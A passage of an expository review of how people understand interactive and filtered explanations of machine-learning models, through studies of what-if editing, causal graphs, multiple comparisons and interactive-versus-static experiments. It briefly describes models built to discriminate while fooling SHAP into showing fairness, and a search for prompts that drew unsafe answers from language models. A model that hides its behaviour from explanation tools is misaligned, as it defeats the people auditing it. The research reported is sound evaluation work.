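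People who receive explanations are less enthusiastic. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study on explanations under the EU's data protection law, reported that experts found the layout of a SHAP plot confusing and that two thought it might mislead people. But it also recorded the view that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because the plot would give them some idea of what to ask about.

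### Bugs found by editing inputs

The What-If Tool's developers collected feedback for 15 months while building it. Four teams and eight individuals at Google tried a prototype on their own models, first while thinking aloud and then during two to three weeks of ordinary work. Five beginners and more than 70 people from the local data science and machine-learning community later took part in workshops.

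Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who loaded 2,000 cases and a model already in use into the tool. The researcher first edited values by hand, then looked at curves of how the prediction changed as each feature varied. For one supposedly important feature, the curve was flat in every case. The researcher checked the code and found a previously unnoticed bug that kept the feature from reaching the model.

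What-if editing worked well here because the researcher had a definite expectation, saw the model's outputs contradict it across many cases, and confirmed the cause outside the tool. A flat curve for one applicant would have been much weaker evidence, because some features affect the output only in combination with others.

The tool's demonstration on census data shows how a single edit can mislead. A neural network predicted a low income for someone with capital gains of $3,411. Raising the gains to $20,000 moved the score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991, so a user might conclude that higher gains always raise the score. But the most similar person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains. The network had learned to associate small gains with a low income, large gains with a high one, and zero gains with either. By default, the tool draws its curve from ten evenly spaced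 values. If gains run from $0 to $100,000, the first two values are about $11,000 apart, so the curve could miss the dip between them unless the user narrows the range.

A group of MIT students used the tool to study stop-and-frisk searches by Boston police. They trained a linear model to predict from police records whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. In many cases, they found that changing only the officer's ID reversed the prediction, and concluded that the officer mattered more than the age, race or gender of the person stopped. They hadn't planned to analyse the officer's identity in any depth.

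The edits show that the students' model relied heavily on the officer's ID, but not that a different officer would have treated the same person differently. Although the model included the time and place of each stop, officers may also have had different assignments that the records didn't capture. The model was a surrogate for the police department's decisions, so the students also needed to know how well it matched those decisions.

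Wexler and colleagues chose these stories to illustrate what their tool can do. They don't report how often users found nothing, or formed a false belief that nobody checked. A study of business users has a similar gap between confidence and correctness. In *What-if Analysis for Business Users*, Gathani (2022) reports that what-if techniques made decisions more efficient and increased the confidence of 22 marketing, sales, product and operations managers, but that the managers needed better support for assessing risk.

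### Why the What-If Tool became less interactive

Wexler and colleagues also removed an interactive feature from the What-If Tool. Users could adjust a model's classification threshold, the minimum score that counts as a positive prediction. In an early version, moving the threshold immediately rearranged a display in which each dot represented a case. They report that users found the constant changes and the resulting delay confusing, even though designers usually consider such a direct link good practice.

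The makers replaced the dots in that part of the tool with tables that count each type of error and curves that show the trade-off between types. These displays still update instantly when the threshold moves, but they give users less movement to follow. Similarly, a loan officer who moves an income slider could probably follow one changing score more easily than 12 bars that change length and order.

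The paper reports that users were much more satisfied with the new display, but it doesn't report how many had complained or whether anyone understood the threshold better afterwards. The redesign reduced both the movement and the delay, so the paper can't separate their effects.

### Three sliders for diabetes risk

*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) is a University of Waterloo study of people without medical training. The researchers built a screen for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from personal details, medical history, laboratory results and genetic data. It showed a patient's predicted risk beside the population average, along with a histogram of other people's risks, a chart of the factors that drove the prediction, and figures for the model's accuracy. When users changed the patient's age, weight or smoking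 status, everything on the screen updated.

The researchers recruited 15 people from their lab-mates, classmates and families. The average age was 28, and most had a background in science or technology. All worked with a sample patient's data and tried to imagine it was their own. They explored the main display for five to eight minutes and answered questions about it. They then spent a similar time on the inputs, with instructions to change weight, age and smoking one at a time and watch how the risk changed.

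Participants rated their understanding of each part of the screen from 1 to 5. Ngai and colleagues then tested their understanding by interviewing them and scoring their answers. This gave eight pairs of scores per person, five for the display and three for the inputs. The researchers compared the scores of nine of the 15 participants. They had set aside five to check the themes they found in the interviews, and one of the other ten hadn't given numerical self-ratings.

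| Part of the screen | Tested understanding higher | Self-rated understanding higher |
|---|---|---|
| Main display | 6 of 9 people | 3 of 9 people |
| Adjustable inputs | 8 of 9 people | 1 of 9 people |

Most participants therefore understood more than they thought, which is the opposite of the illusion of explanatory depth. The clearest exception was participant 14, whose tested understanding was well below their self-rating on both parts.

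One plausible reason for the low self-ratings is that the screen made people feel ignorant about things the questions didn't test. Some participants didn't know that "T2D" stood for type 2 diabetes. Others couldn't tell whether the percentage meant their risk today, over ten years or over a lifetime. Someone could be unsure about both and still correctly explain that the patient's risk was above average. Data scientists looking at a familiar kind of chart get fewer reminders of what they don't know.

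But the result depends on how the researchers marked the answers. They scored three interviews independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, then used the same approach for the other seven. A stricter standard would have lowered the test scores but not the self-ratings, which could have reversed the result for some people. The researchers had also designed the screen themselves, so they may have been inclined to mark generously. They ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

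The study also doesn't show that the sliders caused the better result for the inputs. Nobody used a version without sliders, and everyone saw the inputs second, after several minutes of practice and an interview. The questions about the inputs may have been easier, too.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Participant 14 expected the risk to fall with the patient's weight, but found that "it goes up". Participant 2 became less confident in the model after noticing that smoking had no effect and that some different weights gave the same risk. Participant 8 started with a question about the model but ended up wondering about the effect of weight on the human body, asking, "Is that true? I'm probably gonna look it up now".

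### Why a slider doesn't show the effect of losing weight

When people in the Waterloo study lowered the patient's weight, the patient's cholesterol stayed the same. But losing weight may also change cholesterol and other measurements the model uses, so the edited patient may be out-of-distribution, as Ngai and colleagues point out. For example, a weight of 60 kg and the blood profile of someone who weighs 110 kg are each common, but the combination may be rare.

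Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers built models that discriminated against a protected group on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates, so SHAP's explanations made the models look fair. A person who makes unrealistic edits with a slider could be fooled in the same way.

Even when the edited case is realistic, the slider may give the wrong answer to the question the user has in mind. Suppose a model calculates the risk of diabetes, in percent, with this invented formula:

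risk = 10 × cholesterol − 0.1 × weight − 25

The patient weighs 85 kg and has a cholesterol level of 6.0. Suppose that losing 10 kg would also lower their cholesterol to 5.6.

| Case | Weight | Cholesterol | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient today | 85 kg | 6.0 | 26.5% |
| The patient after moving the weight slider | 75 kg | 6.0 | 27.5% |
| The patient after losing 10 kg | 75 kg | 5.6 | 23.5% |

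Moving the weight slider down raises the predicted risk by one point, while actually losing the weight would lower it by three. The slider correctly shows what the model does when only the weight changes, but the patient wanted to know what would happen if they lost weight, which would change two of the model's inputs.

A model can learn a minus sign in front of weight from accurate data, even though it may look like a mistake. Cholesterol already carries some of the information that weight provides. Once the model has taken cholesterol into account, the remaining association between weight and diabetes can be positive or negative. This may be what happened in Waterloo, or the model may have behaved erratically on unfamiliar inputs; the study doesn't establish which.

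The 23.5% is the model's prediction for a patient with these measurements, and it might not be this patient's new risk either. The model learned from differences between people, not from changes in the same people over time. For instance, some people in the data may have been thin because they were ill, since unexplained weight loss can be a symptom of diabetes. A model trained on them could predict well and still be a poor guide to what happens when a healthy person loses weight on purpose.

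The same two problems arise with loan applications. Someone who earns £30,000 might get a £45,000 salary by changing employers, but that would also cut their years in the current job to zero. A loan officer who moves only the income slider would see an approval that the applicant might never get. Even if the bank approved the loan, the higher score wouldn't prove that the new salary had made the applicant more likely to repay.

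People make this mistake with static charts too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a doctor who sees SHAP values for a patient, and calls it a common misinterpretation to treat such values as evidence of causal relationships in the real world. Sliders probably make the mistake more tempting, because moving one feels like running an experiment, and it is one, but on the model rather than the real world.

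### Passing a change on to other variables

Hoque and Mueller (2021) designed Outcome-Explorer, a tool that lets users edit one variable and updates the others that depend on it. It displays a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. In their house-price example, distance from the city affects how industrial an area is, which affects property tax, which affects the price. When the user changes the distance, the tool recalculates the other three in turn.

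The calculation uses a linear equation for each variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of distance lowers industry by 0.5, one extra unit of industry raises tax by 0.6, and one extra unit of tax lowers the price by 0.4. Along this path, one extra unit of distance raises the price by 0.12 (−0.5 × 0.6 × −0.4). If several paths lead from distance to price, the total effect is the sum of their effects.

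Users can also set a variable in the middle of the chain. If they fix the property tax at 300, the tool fades the arrows leading into it, and changes in industry no longer reach the price through tax. Users can therefore see whether the tool is holding a variable fixed or letting it respond, which the Waterloo screen didn't show for cholesterol.

An algorithm proposes a graph from the data and an expert corrects its arrows, but several different graphs may fit the same data. Hoque and Mueller acknowledge that unmeasured common causes can make an arrow look stronger or weaker than it is. If the graph is wrong, the tool will show changes that wouldn't happen, and users may believe the result more readily because it is labeled causal. Three machine-learning researchers who tried the tool recommended adding disclaimers for this reason.

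In Outcome-Explorer, the causal graph is also the model that makes the predictions, so there is no surrogate that could be unfaithful. A bank with an existing black-box model would have to use the graph differently. It could follow the arrows to work out how an applicant's other details would change when one changes, then run the black-box model on the updated details. This would produce the last row of the diabetes table instead of the middle one, but it wouldn't show that the model's prediction was correct in the real world.

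The full tool also has a "realism meter" to discourage people from creating implausible cases. The software sorts the real data into clusters and calculates the probability that the edited case belongs to a particular cluster. It labels a probability near 1 "common" and one near 0 "rare". But this probability is relative to the other clusters, so it can be close to 1 for a case that resembles nothing in the data.

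Suppose two equally large clusters on one scale are centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A case at −20 would almost never occur, because it is 20 standard deviations from the nearer centre. But it is so much closer to the first cluster than to the second that its probability of belonging to the first is practically 1, so under the paper's formula the meter would show it as common. A better meter would measure how many real cases lie near the edited one.

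### How people did with Outcome-Explorer

Hoque and Mueller tested a simpler version, with the causal graph but no realism meter, on 18 people aged 19 to 35 who had no machine-learning expertise. Each person also used a comparison screen with input boxes and SHAP charts. The same causal model made the predictions on both screens. Participants had to reach a target, such as reducing a house price from $35,000 to $25,000, with the fewest and smallest changes possible.

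| Average per person | SHAP charts | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that couldn't affect the outcome | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| Changes to all variables | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |

With the causal graph, people made 47% fewer changes to variables that could have no effect at that point. The differences in total changes and time weren't statistically significant. Subtracting the first row from the second shows that people made about seven changes to the variables that did matter with either screen. Their trust in the system was also about the same with both.

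The SHAP charts showed that the irrelevant variables had zero importance, but people changed them anyway. Some suspected that those variables might have an indirect effect or start to matter later. This is a reasonable suspicion about many models, and a SHAP bar of zero doesn't rule it out. The faded arrows made it clear that these variables would not matter, even indirectly or later.

Hoque and Mueller treat the fall in useless changes as evidence of better understanding, but people could have made fewer of them just by avoiding variables with faded arrows. Participants didn't have to predict what the model would do in a new case, so the large gain in self-rated understanding wasn't checked against a test of understanding. Both screens let people edit inputs, so the study compares two ways of explaining a model rather than interactive and static displays. It also didn't test whether people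 drew better conclusions about real houses, which would be the main reason to want a causal graph.

### Editing pictures of birds

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, watched 24 people use explanations of how a model identified birds in photographs. Each explanation was a heatmap over the picture, a bar chart of concepts such as "wings", or a set of important image regions. Each type had a static version and three interactive ones. One interactive version let participants filter out less important details, another let them point at part of the explanation to get more information about it, and the third let them edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to a blue one, and see whether the prediction and the explanation changed.

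Editing was the most demanding version. Twelve people found it overwhelming because several things could change on the screen at once, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, participants coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next.

But editing also cleared up some confusion. The static bar chart, which crossed out concepts that weren't in the picture, puzzled sixteen people. Six read it more accurately after they edited the bird and watched the chart change. One said that changing a colour helped them understand what the crossing-out was for. These six corrected a misreading of the display, which is easier to fix than a false belief about the model because the display responds directly to the edit.

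Twenty people said that editing helped them understand the model's reasoning in general. But their ratings of a statement about understanding the model didn't differ significantly between the static and interactive versions.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers might limit users to one edit at a time, so that each effect has a clear cause. This would reduce the confusion, but users would miss any effect that depends on two parts of the bird together, as an officer does when moving one slider at a time. If each of six parts has two options, users making single edits to the original would see only seven of the 64 possible pictures, including the original.

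The explanations were mock-ups that the researchers made by hand to control what each participant saw. The study can therefore show how people explore and what confuses them, but not whether they formed true beliefs about a working model. Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, and some wanted longer. All had an academic or research affiliation. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might be less patient about undoing each edit.

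Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believe, but they didn't test for this. To test it, researchers would need to record each person's beliefs beforehand, log every edit, and check whether people stopped sooner when the explanation matched those beliefs.

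## Experiments on filtering and false conclusions

A loan officer can also reach false conclusions without editing anything, by filtering past applicants and looking at accurate charts of one group after another. One reason is that anyone who looks at enough groups will find some that stand out by chance. Another is that a filtered group usually differs from the other applicants in more than the feature used to filter it. Researchers have mostly studied these problems in people exploring ordinary data, and less in people filtering a model's behaviour.

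### Twenty looks at pure noise

Even if the bank's model ignores where applicants live, refusal rates will vary between regions because each region has a different handful of applicants. An officer who filters the refusals by each of 20 regions in turn might take a region seriously only if its rate is so unusual that chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. Each check then has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms across all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the officer has about a 64% chance of at least one.

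Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It matters even with fewer looks. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance of at least one false finding in ten looks at about 40%. Real filters often overlap, as when someone looks at the self-employed and then at the young self-employed, so the looks aren't independent and the 64% is only a guide. But overlap doesn't change the average number of false findings in 20 looks at noise, which is one.

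The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of looks grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of looks, so each of the 20 regions would have to meet a 0.25% threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it misses more real patterns. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. Both corrections require the number of looks, which an officer who has been clicking on filters for an hour probably doesn't know.

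### Crediting the wrong feature

Suppose a model refuses everyone who earns less than £25,000 and ignores everything else. If 40% of self-employed applicants and 15% of employees earn less than that, filtering by employment type will show refusal rates of 40% and 15%. The officer could easily conclude that the model penalises self-employment. Because the difference in refusal rates is real, it would appear again in new data, and no correction for multiple comparisons would remove it.

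A pattern can even reverse when the data are split into groups. *VISPUR* (Teng, Ahn and Lin, 2023) describes data on a US job-training programme whose participants earned less overall than non-participants. Yet participants earned more than non-participants both among Black people and among everyone else. The reversal probably arose because Black people in the data faced greater disadvantages, which lowered their earnings and made them more likely to join. Someone who filtered only by participation might have recommended closing the programme even though it worked.

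### What students found in synthetic data

To measure how often people report false patterns, researchers need data whose true patterns they know. For *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) therefore generated their own data. They gave 28 university students a tool for making charts and filtering them, and a dataset about either a shopping website's customers or people's sleep. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in detail.

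The software generated a different dataset of 300 or 1,000 records for each student. It paired the attributes at random, correlated the two attributes in each pair, and left everything else independent. Age might be related to income for one student and to time spent on the website for another. The students had up to 15 minutes to explore and were asked to write down "any reliable observations".

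The students reported 155 findings. In 119 of them, a student claimed that a pattern existed, and 91 of those claims were false. In the other 36, a student said there was no pattern, and 35 of those were right. On average, 62.5% of a student's findings were wrong. Students weren't significantly more accurate with the larger datasets.

These error rates would probably have been lower if the data had contained more real patterns. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which make 66 possible pairs, and only six of those pairs were related. Someone who picked pairs at random and declared them related would have been wrong 91% of the time, so the students did better than guessing. Zgraggen warns that the rate may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets.

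Every student could filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering added to the errors. It also has no figures for confidence. The students presumably believed the findings they wrote down as reliable, but about a quarter said at some point that they would want to check a finding with a statistical test.

The researchers then ran those tests for the students in three ways. They first tested each student's findings on the data the student had explored, correcting for the number of findings reported. Of the patterns that passed, 11% were still false. This is because the method is circular. Students report a pattern because it looks strong in their dataset, so it will tend to pass a test on the same data.

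Next, they generated new data from the same statistical model and tested the findings on it. The share of false patterns fell to about 5%. This is the safest method, but new data can be expensive or impossible to get.

The last method used the original data but corrected for every comparison the student had made, including those that seemed too dull to report. To count these, an experimenter and each student watched a recording of the session overlaid with the student's eye movements, and the experimenter asked what the student had been comparing at each step. This turned up 620 unreported comparisons, four for every reported finding. Correcting for all the comparisons worked nearly as well as collecting new data. Such reviews would be impractical for bank staff, but software could keep a rough count by logging the filters they use.

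### When mistakes cost points

Sarma and colleagues thought the earlier experiment might make people look more careless than they are, because the students lost nothing by reporting a false pattern and their charts didn't show how uncertain an average was. In a new experiment, 180 people recruited online looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in a sales region, and participants had to decide whether the region as a whole was profitable. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly.

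The scoring rewarded people for keeping false findings to 25% or less, but the average participant exceeded that limit. The share of false findings was 39% for people who saw each average with a bar showing its uncertainty and 34% for those who saw a full probability curve. A statistical rule that ignored the number of charts would have produced about 45% false findings, and people who saw only a dot for each store did worse than that.

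Participants were no more cautious about each chart with 20 charts than with 12. Although 37 people said they adjusted their strategy, usually after losing points, only two described taking the number of charts into account from the start. An officer who applies filters one at a time has even less reason to think about the total, because the earlier charts are no longer on the screen. The officer also gets no score after each conclusion.

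Everyone in this experiment played for points, so the results can't show how much the incentives helped. Focused questions may help more than incentives. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Battle and Heer in which people used the data tool Tableau to answer specific questions and got at most 25% of them wrong.

### Showing a similar group beside the filtered one

The officer who blames self-employment for refusals caused by low income needs a fairer comparison, and more data and stricter tests wouldn't provide it. *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021) describes CoFact, a tool that tries to supply such a comparison whenever the user applies a filter.

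If the officer filters to the self-employed, the tool measures how much each other applicant differs from each self-employed applicant on the remaining features, then averages these differences for each person. The half with the lowest average differences become a comparison group, and the rest form a third group. The screen shows the outcome for all three groups. Kaul and colleagues call the comparison group a "counterfactual subset", but it contains real cases, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes an altered case.

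In the invented example, 15% of employees earn less than £25,000. If all of them fall into the more similar half, the refusal rate will be 30% in that half and zero in the other. The officer would see 40% for the self-employed next to 30% for similar employees, which strongly suggests that something other than self-employment is affecting refusals. But a gap of ten percentage points remains, even though the model ignores self-employment, because half of all employees is too broad a group to match the self-employed closely.

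Thirty people took part in a study of the tool, and half of them saw the comparison group. The participants worked through filters that the researchers had chosen, on data about house prices, Covid-19 policies and reoffending. After each filter, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the filtered feature influenced the outcome.

The researchers called a filter weak if the filtered group and the similar group had much the same outcomes, and strong if their outcomes differed a lot. For weak filters, average confidence was 3.26 among people who saw the similar group and 4.32 among those who didn't. For strong filters, it was a little over 5 in both cases, with no significant difference. The effect was larger when people saw both versions, with and without the similar group. One weak filter selected defendants with a high risk score for violent reoffending. People who first judged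 it without the similar group lowered their confidence from 5.33 to 3.13 after seeing that group.

So the display made people less confident in the cases its designers intended, without making them doubt everything. The study did not establish whether it made them more accurate, because it used real data in which nobody knew the true influence of each feature, and it defined weak and strong filters by the same comparison that the tool displayed.

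That comparison can also mislead. If a training course raises earnings by helping people get better jobs, comparing its graduates with similar people in equally good jobs will make the course look ineffective. Some participants wanted to know which features the tool used to judge similarity and to choose those features themselves. Choosing them would help experts avoid this mistake, but it would also let other users keep changing the features until the result looked right to them.

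### Searching for groups where a model fails

Filters can also select cases by how a model handles them. A data scientist might want to know which groups of customers a model gets wrong most often, but there may be too many possible groups to check by hand. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) calculate in *Divisi* that 100 features with two values each allow over 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions for defining a group. If software tested every rule on pure noise with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 65,000 would look like findings.

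Divisi searches only part of this space. It samples cases, finds the highest-scoring single conditions that each case meets, and extends the best ones by adding more conditions. In a test on a model that predicts income from census data, the search found that the model had an error rate of 25.3% for married people with no capital gains or losses, compared with 11.6% overall. That group makes up 38% of the data, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

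A search for the groups with the highest error rates will also pick out groups whose rates are high by chance, which is a serious concern for smaller groups. Divisi therefore splits the data, searches one part, and displays each group's figures from the other. This protection weakens as people use the tool, because they re-rank and edit the rules while looking at figures from the second part. When they choose the most striking of those figures, they bring back some of the original problem.

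Editing the rules does help users avoid crediting the wrong feature. Sivaraman and colleagues used Divisi to find prompts that led language models to give unsafe answers. When a prompt contained words about both law enforcement and laws, both recorded answers were unsafe 84% of the time. The figure was still 80% when the rule required only the words about enforcement, but 52% when it required only the words about laws. The words about enforcement therefore accounted for most of the pattern, although they may only be a sign of what the prompts were asking for.

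Thirteen data scientists tried Divisi on a survey of airline passengers. They first looked for groups of dissatisfied customers in the data, then for groups whose satisfaction a model often predicted wrongly. Several were surprised that flight delays didn't feature more among the dissatisfied groups. Five wondered whether some of the patterns were random or spurious, but they had no direct way to check this in Divisi. The study had no comparison tool and did not measure the accuracy of people's conclusions or their confidence in them.

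### Filtering explanations written by AI

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports the most direct test of filtering on explanations. A model answers multiple-choice questions about pictures and writes an explanation for each answer. Other software scores each explanation on whether the picture supports its claims, whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and whether it mentions the relevant objects. None of these scores measures faithfulness, because an explanation can fit the picture perfectly without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

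Sixteen practitioners, most of them PhD students, had ten minutes with each of two tools to find faulty explanations or questionable scores. ExCritique let them filter by any combination of scores, while the other tool, a spreadsheet, only let them sort. They flagged an average of 2.44 problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). They opened about six examples with each tool.

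The researchers didn't check whether the flagged problems were real, so a false alarm counted as much as a correct finding. ExCritique also had linked charts and a map of the examples, and either could have helped as much as the filters.

Participants rated their own understanding of both the explanations' quality and the scores higher with ExCritique. For the explanations' quality, the median rating was 6.5 out of 7, against 5.5. Their trust in the scores didn't differ significantly. The study didn't test their understanding or ask how confident they were in each problem they flagged. Because there were five rating questions, a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, and the two significant results had p-values of 0.015 and 0.011. Hossain and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and unadjusted.

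When users filter by a score, the score's errors also affect which examples they see. In one example, the model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they were competing. The explanation got full marks for mentioning the relevant objects because it named both animals. A user who filtered for low values of that score would not have seen this example.

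### From filtered data to filtered models

The experiments with known truth or confidence ratings all concern conclusions about data. Divisi and ExCritique concern models, but neither study checked people's conclusions, so the students' rate of 91 false claims in 119 can't be assumed to hold for claims about models. But when an officer generalises from past applicants to future ones, it is still true that more comparisons produce more patterns by chance. Explanation charts increase this risk because they add comparisons. A chart with 12 bars, viewed for each of 20 groups, gives the officer 240 chances to notice something odd.

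Patterns in a model's decisions are easier to test than patterns in the world, because the officer needs only to run the model on new applications to see its decisions immediately. Patterns in the model's errors take longer to test, because the bank has to wait to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

An officer who suspects that the model penalises self-employment can also change the employment status of every self-employed applicant and rerun the model. If no decision changes, employment status alone didn't cause the refusals. This test wasn't possible for the job-training programme. The edited applicants still have to be realistic, and the test misses effects that appear only when several details change together.

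When the charts come from a surrogate, its fidelity may also be much lower inside a filtered group, so the pattern may exist only in the surrogate. The officer couldn't detect this by running only the surrogate on new applications, because it would produce the same error. The officer would have to check for the pattern in the black-box model's decisions.

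## Experiments comparing interactive with static explanations

Researchers test whether interactivity changes what people understand by randomly assigning them an interactive or a static explanation, then asking everyone the same questions. If interactivity causes false confidence, people given the interactive version should rate their understanding higher without doing better on the test. Few experiments have measured both self-rated understanding and test performance, and their results conflict.

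### An admissions model with editable applicants

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people recruited online to work out how a model judged applicants to a US master's programme. The researchers invented 100 applicants to match a public university's published statistics, graded them by hand, and trained a linear model to sort applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. About 70% of the participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

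One group saw only a list of the attributes the model considered. The other four groups saw applicants' details and the model's decisions. Two of these groups used an interactive version that let them change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. The other two used a static version and could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One interactive and one static version also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

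Everyone then took a quiz with 12 questions, such as how the model would classify a new applicant or which change would most improve an applicant's chances. People can guess that better grades help without learning anything about the model, so the researchers also hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if their values increased. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

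The group averages below follow from the paper's regression results.

| Version | Quiz score (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

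Interaction raised the quiz score by about 1.8 questions without the chart and 1.5 with it. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of 2.06, but their baseline seems to combine the static version without a chart and the plain list. The gain is large either way, roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation. People also spent about four minutes longer with the interactive versions than with the static ones, which may partly explain why they learned more.

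Self-rated understanding rose by about 0.4 points alongside the better scores, so the experiment gives no sign that interaction made people falsely confident. It does suggest that self-ratings depend only weakly on what people know. Participants who had seen only a list of attributes rated their understanding at 4.70 out of 7, while getting fewer than five of the 12 questions right. People with more technical experience rated themselves higher without scoring higher, and those with a degree got about one more question right but didn't rate themselves higher.

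The quiz may also have favoured the interactive groups. Cheng and colleagues describe the time in the table as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, which suggests that participants could still use the tool while answering. Those who could edit an applicant's details could then have entered the details from a question and read off the answer. Correct answers found this way would show that people could operate the tool, but not that they had learned how the model behaved.

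### Predictions about defendants

People who understand a model better should be better at deciding when to follow its advice. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether interactive explanations improve these decisions. Participants made predictions using three datasets. Two were about US defendants, and participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release or, in the COMPAS data, reoffend within two years. For the third, they read a short online biography and predicted whether the person was a physician, surgeon, professor, teacher or psychologist.

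Each dataset had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six groups. Most groups first studied five or six training examples with explanations, and everyone then made 20 predictions. The groups differed in whether they had static help, interactive help or no help in each phase. The static screen showed the model's prediction and used colours to mark which features counted for or against it. The interactive screen also let people edit a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed.

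People's predictions weren't significantly more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones on any of the datasets, and interactive explanations didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In the pretrial data, the group with interactive help in both phases agreed with the model's wrong predictions most often, although the difference from static help wasn't significant. Liu and colleagues chose groups of 216 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect, so they probably didn't miss a large benefit.

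Even so, on both sets of defendants, participants with interactive help in both phases were more likely than those with static help in both to say that the help during the predictions was useful. This wasn't true for the biographies, an easier task. The interactive groups took a median of 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others.

The experiment shows that people can value a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. It didn't test how well they understood the model, and they rated the tool's usefulness, not their own understanding. In a pilot study with 15 people, some barely touched the controls and others played with them excessively, which suggests one reason the tool didn't improve decisions. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video and reminders for the main experiment, but these may not have been enough.

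For an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues also asked participants which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial data, people who had used interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often than the static groups did, and prior convictions less often. In the Compas data, they chose race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases and make them less likely to identify the important features.

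The pretrial results fit this account better than the Compas results. The researchers judged importance by how strongly each feature correlated with what the defendants later did. Prior convictions were among the top three features in the pretrial data, so choosing them less often was a mistake by this standard. But race was among the top three in the Compas data, so participants who chose it agreed with the standard, as Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

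The standard also doesn't measure understanding of the model, because a feature can correlate with reoffending without having much weight in the model. Participants also reported what had influenced them, not what had influenced the model. Someone who moved an age slider, saw the prediction change and then paid more attention to age may have learned something true about the model. It would still be worrying if a judge did this with race, because of fairness as well as false beliefs.

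### Unequal information

People with the interactive versions had more control and also saw more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that this makes it hard to tell whether manipulation helps people or whether they would have learned just as much from the extra information alone.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who earns less than £40,000. A loan officer with a static screen can scroll through 20 past applicants. The highest earner among those refused earns £31,000 and the lowest earner among those approved earns £52,000, so the officer knows only that the threshold is between the two. An officer with an income slider can try the midpoint and halve the gap with each attempt. After five attempts, they know the threshold to within about £650.

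An officer who used a slider to see five of the model's results would do better on a test of its decisions, but so would someone who read the same five results in a printed list. Cheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of the results people saw, because people with the static version could see only the applicants the researchers had picked.

Extra information can improve users' understanding even when they interact little with an explanation. Kölmel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on loan applications in which people who explored several counterfactual explanations did better on tests of understanding, and rated their own understanding higher, than people who saw only one.

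A fairer design would record what one person does with the interactive version and play it back to someone else who can't control it. Both would see the same inputs and outputs, so any difference in their scores would come from being in control. The second person might learn less because they were watching the answers to someone else's questions, but that disadvantage is part of what advocates of interaction mean when they say people learn by testing their own hypotheses.

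When an interactive group does better than a static one, the reason may be that it had more information. A finding that the interactive group did no better despite having more information is stronger evidence against the benefit of interaction. Liu and colleagues' interactive screen listed the model's weights and let people edit the inputs, while the static screen showed only colours. People made no better predictions with the interactive screen.

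In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a laboratory experiment with 80 people who weren't experts in AI or insurance. All participants saw the price of a fictional customer's car insurance and a card for each feature showing its SHAP value. Some could also reorder the cards and open a page showing how the price would change if one feature had a different value. In an example from the paper, a customer who pays €187.22 would pay €143.91 with one model of car and €236.81 with another.

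Some participants also received background information, such as an explanation of how the system calculates prices and a note that it ignores gender. The resulting four groups answered 22 questions while using the screen.

| Average score out of 22 | Without the extra prices and sorting | With the extra prices and sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Without background information | 14.37 | 14.32 |
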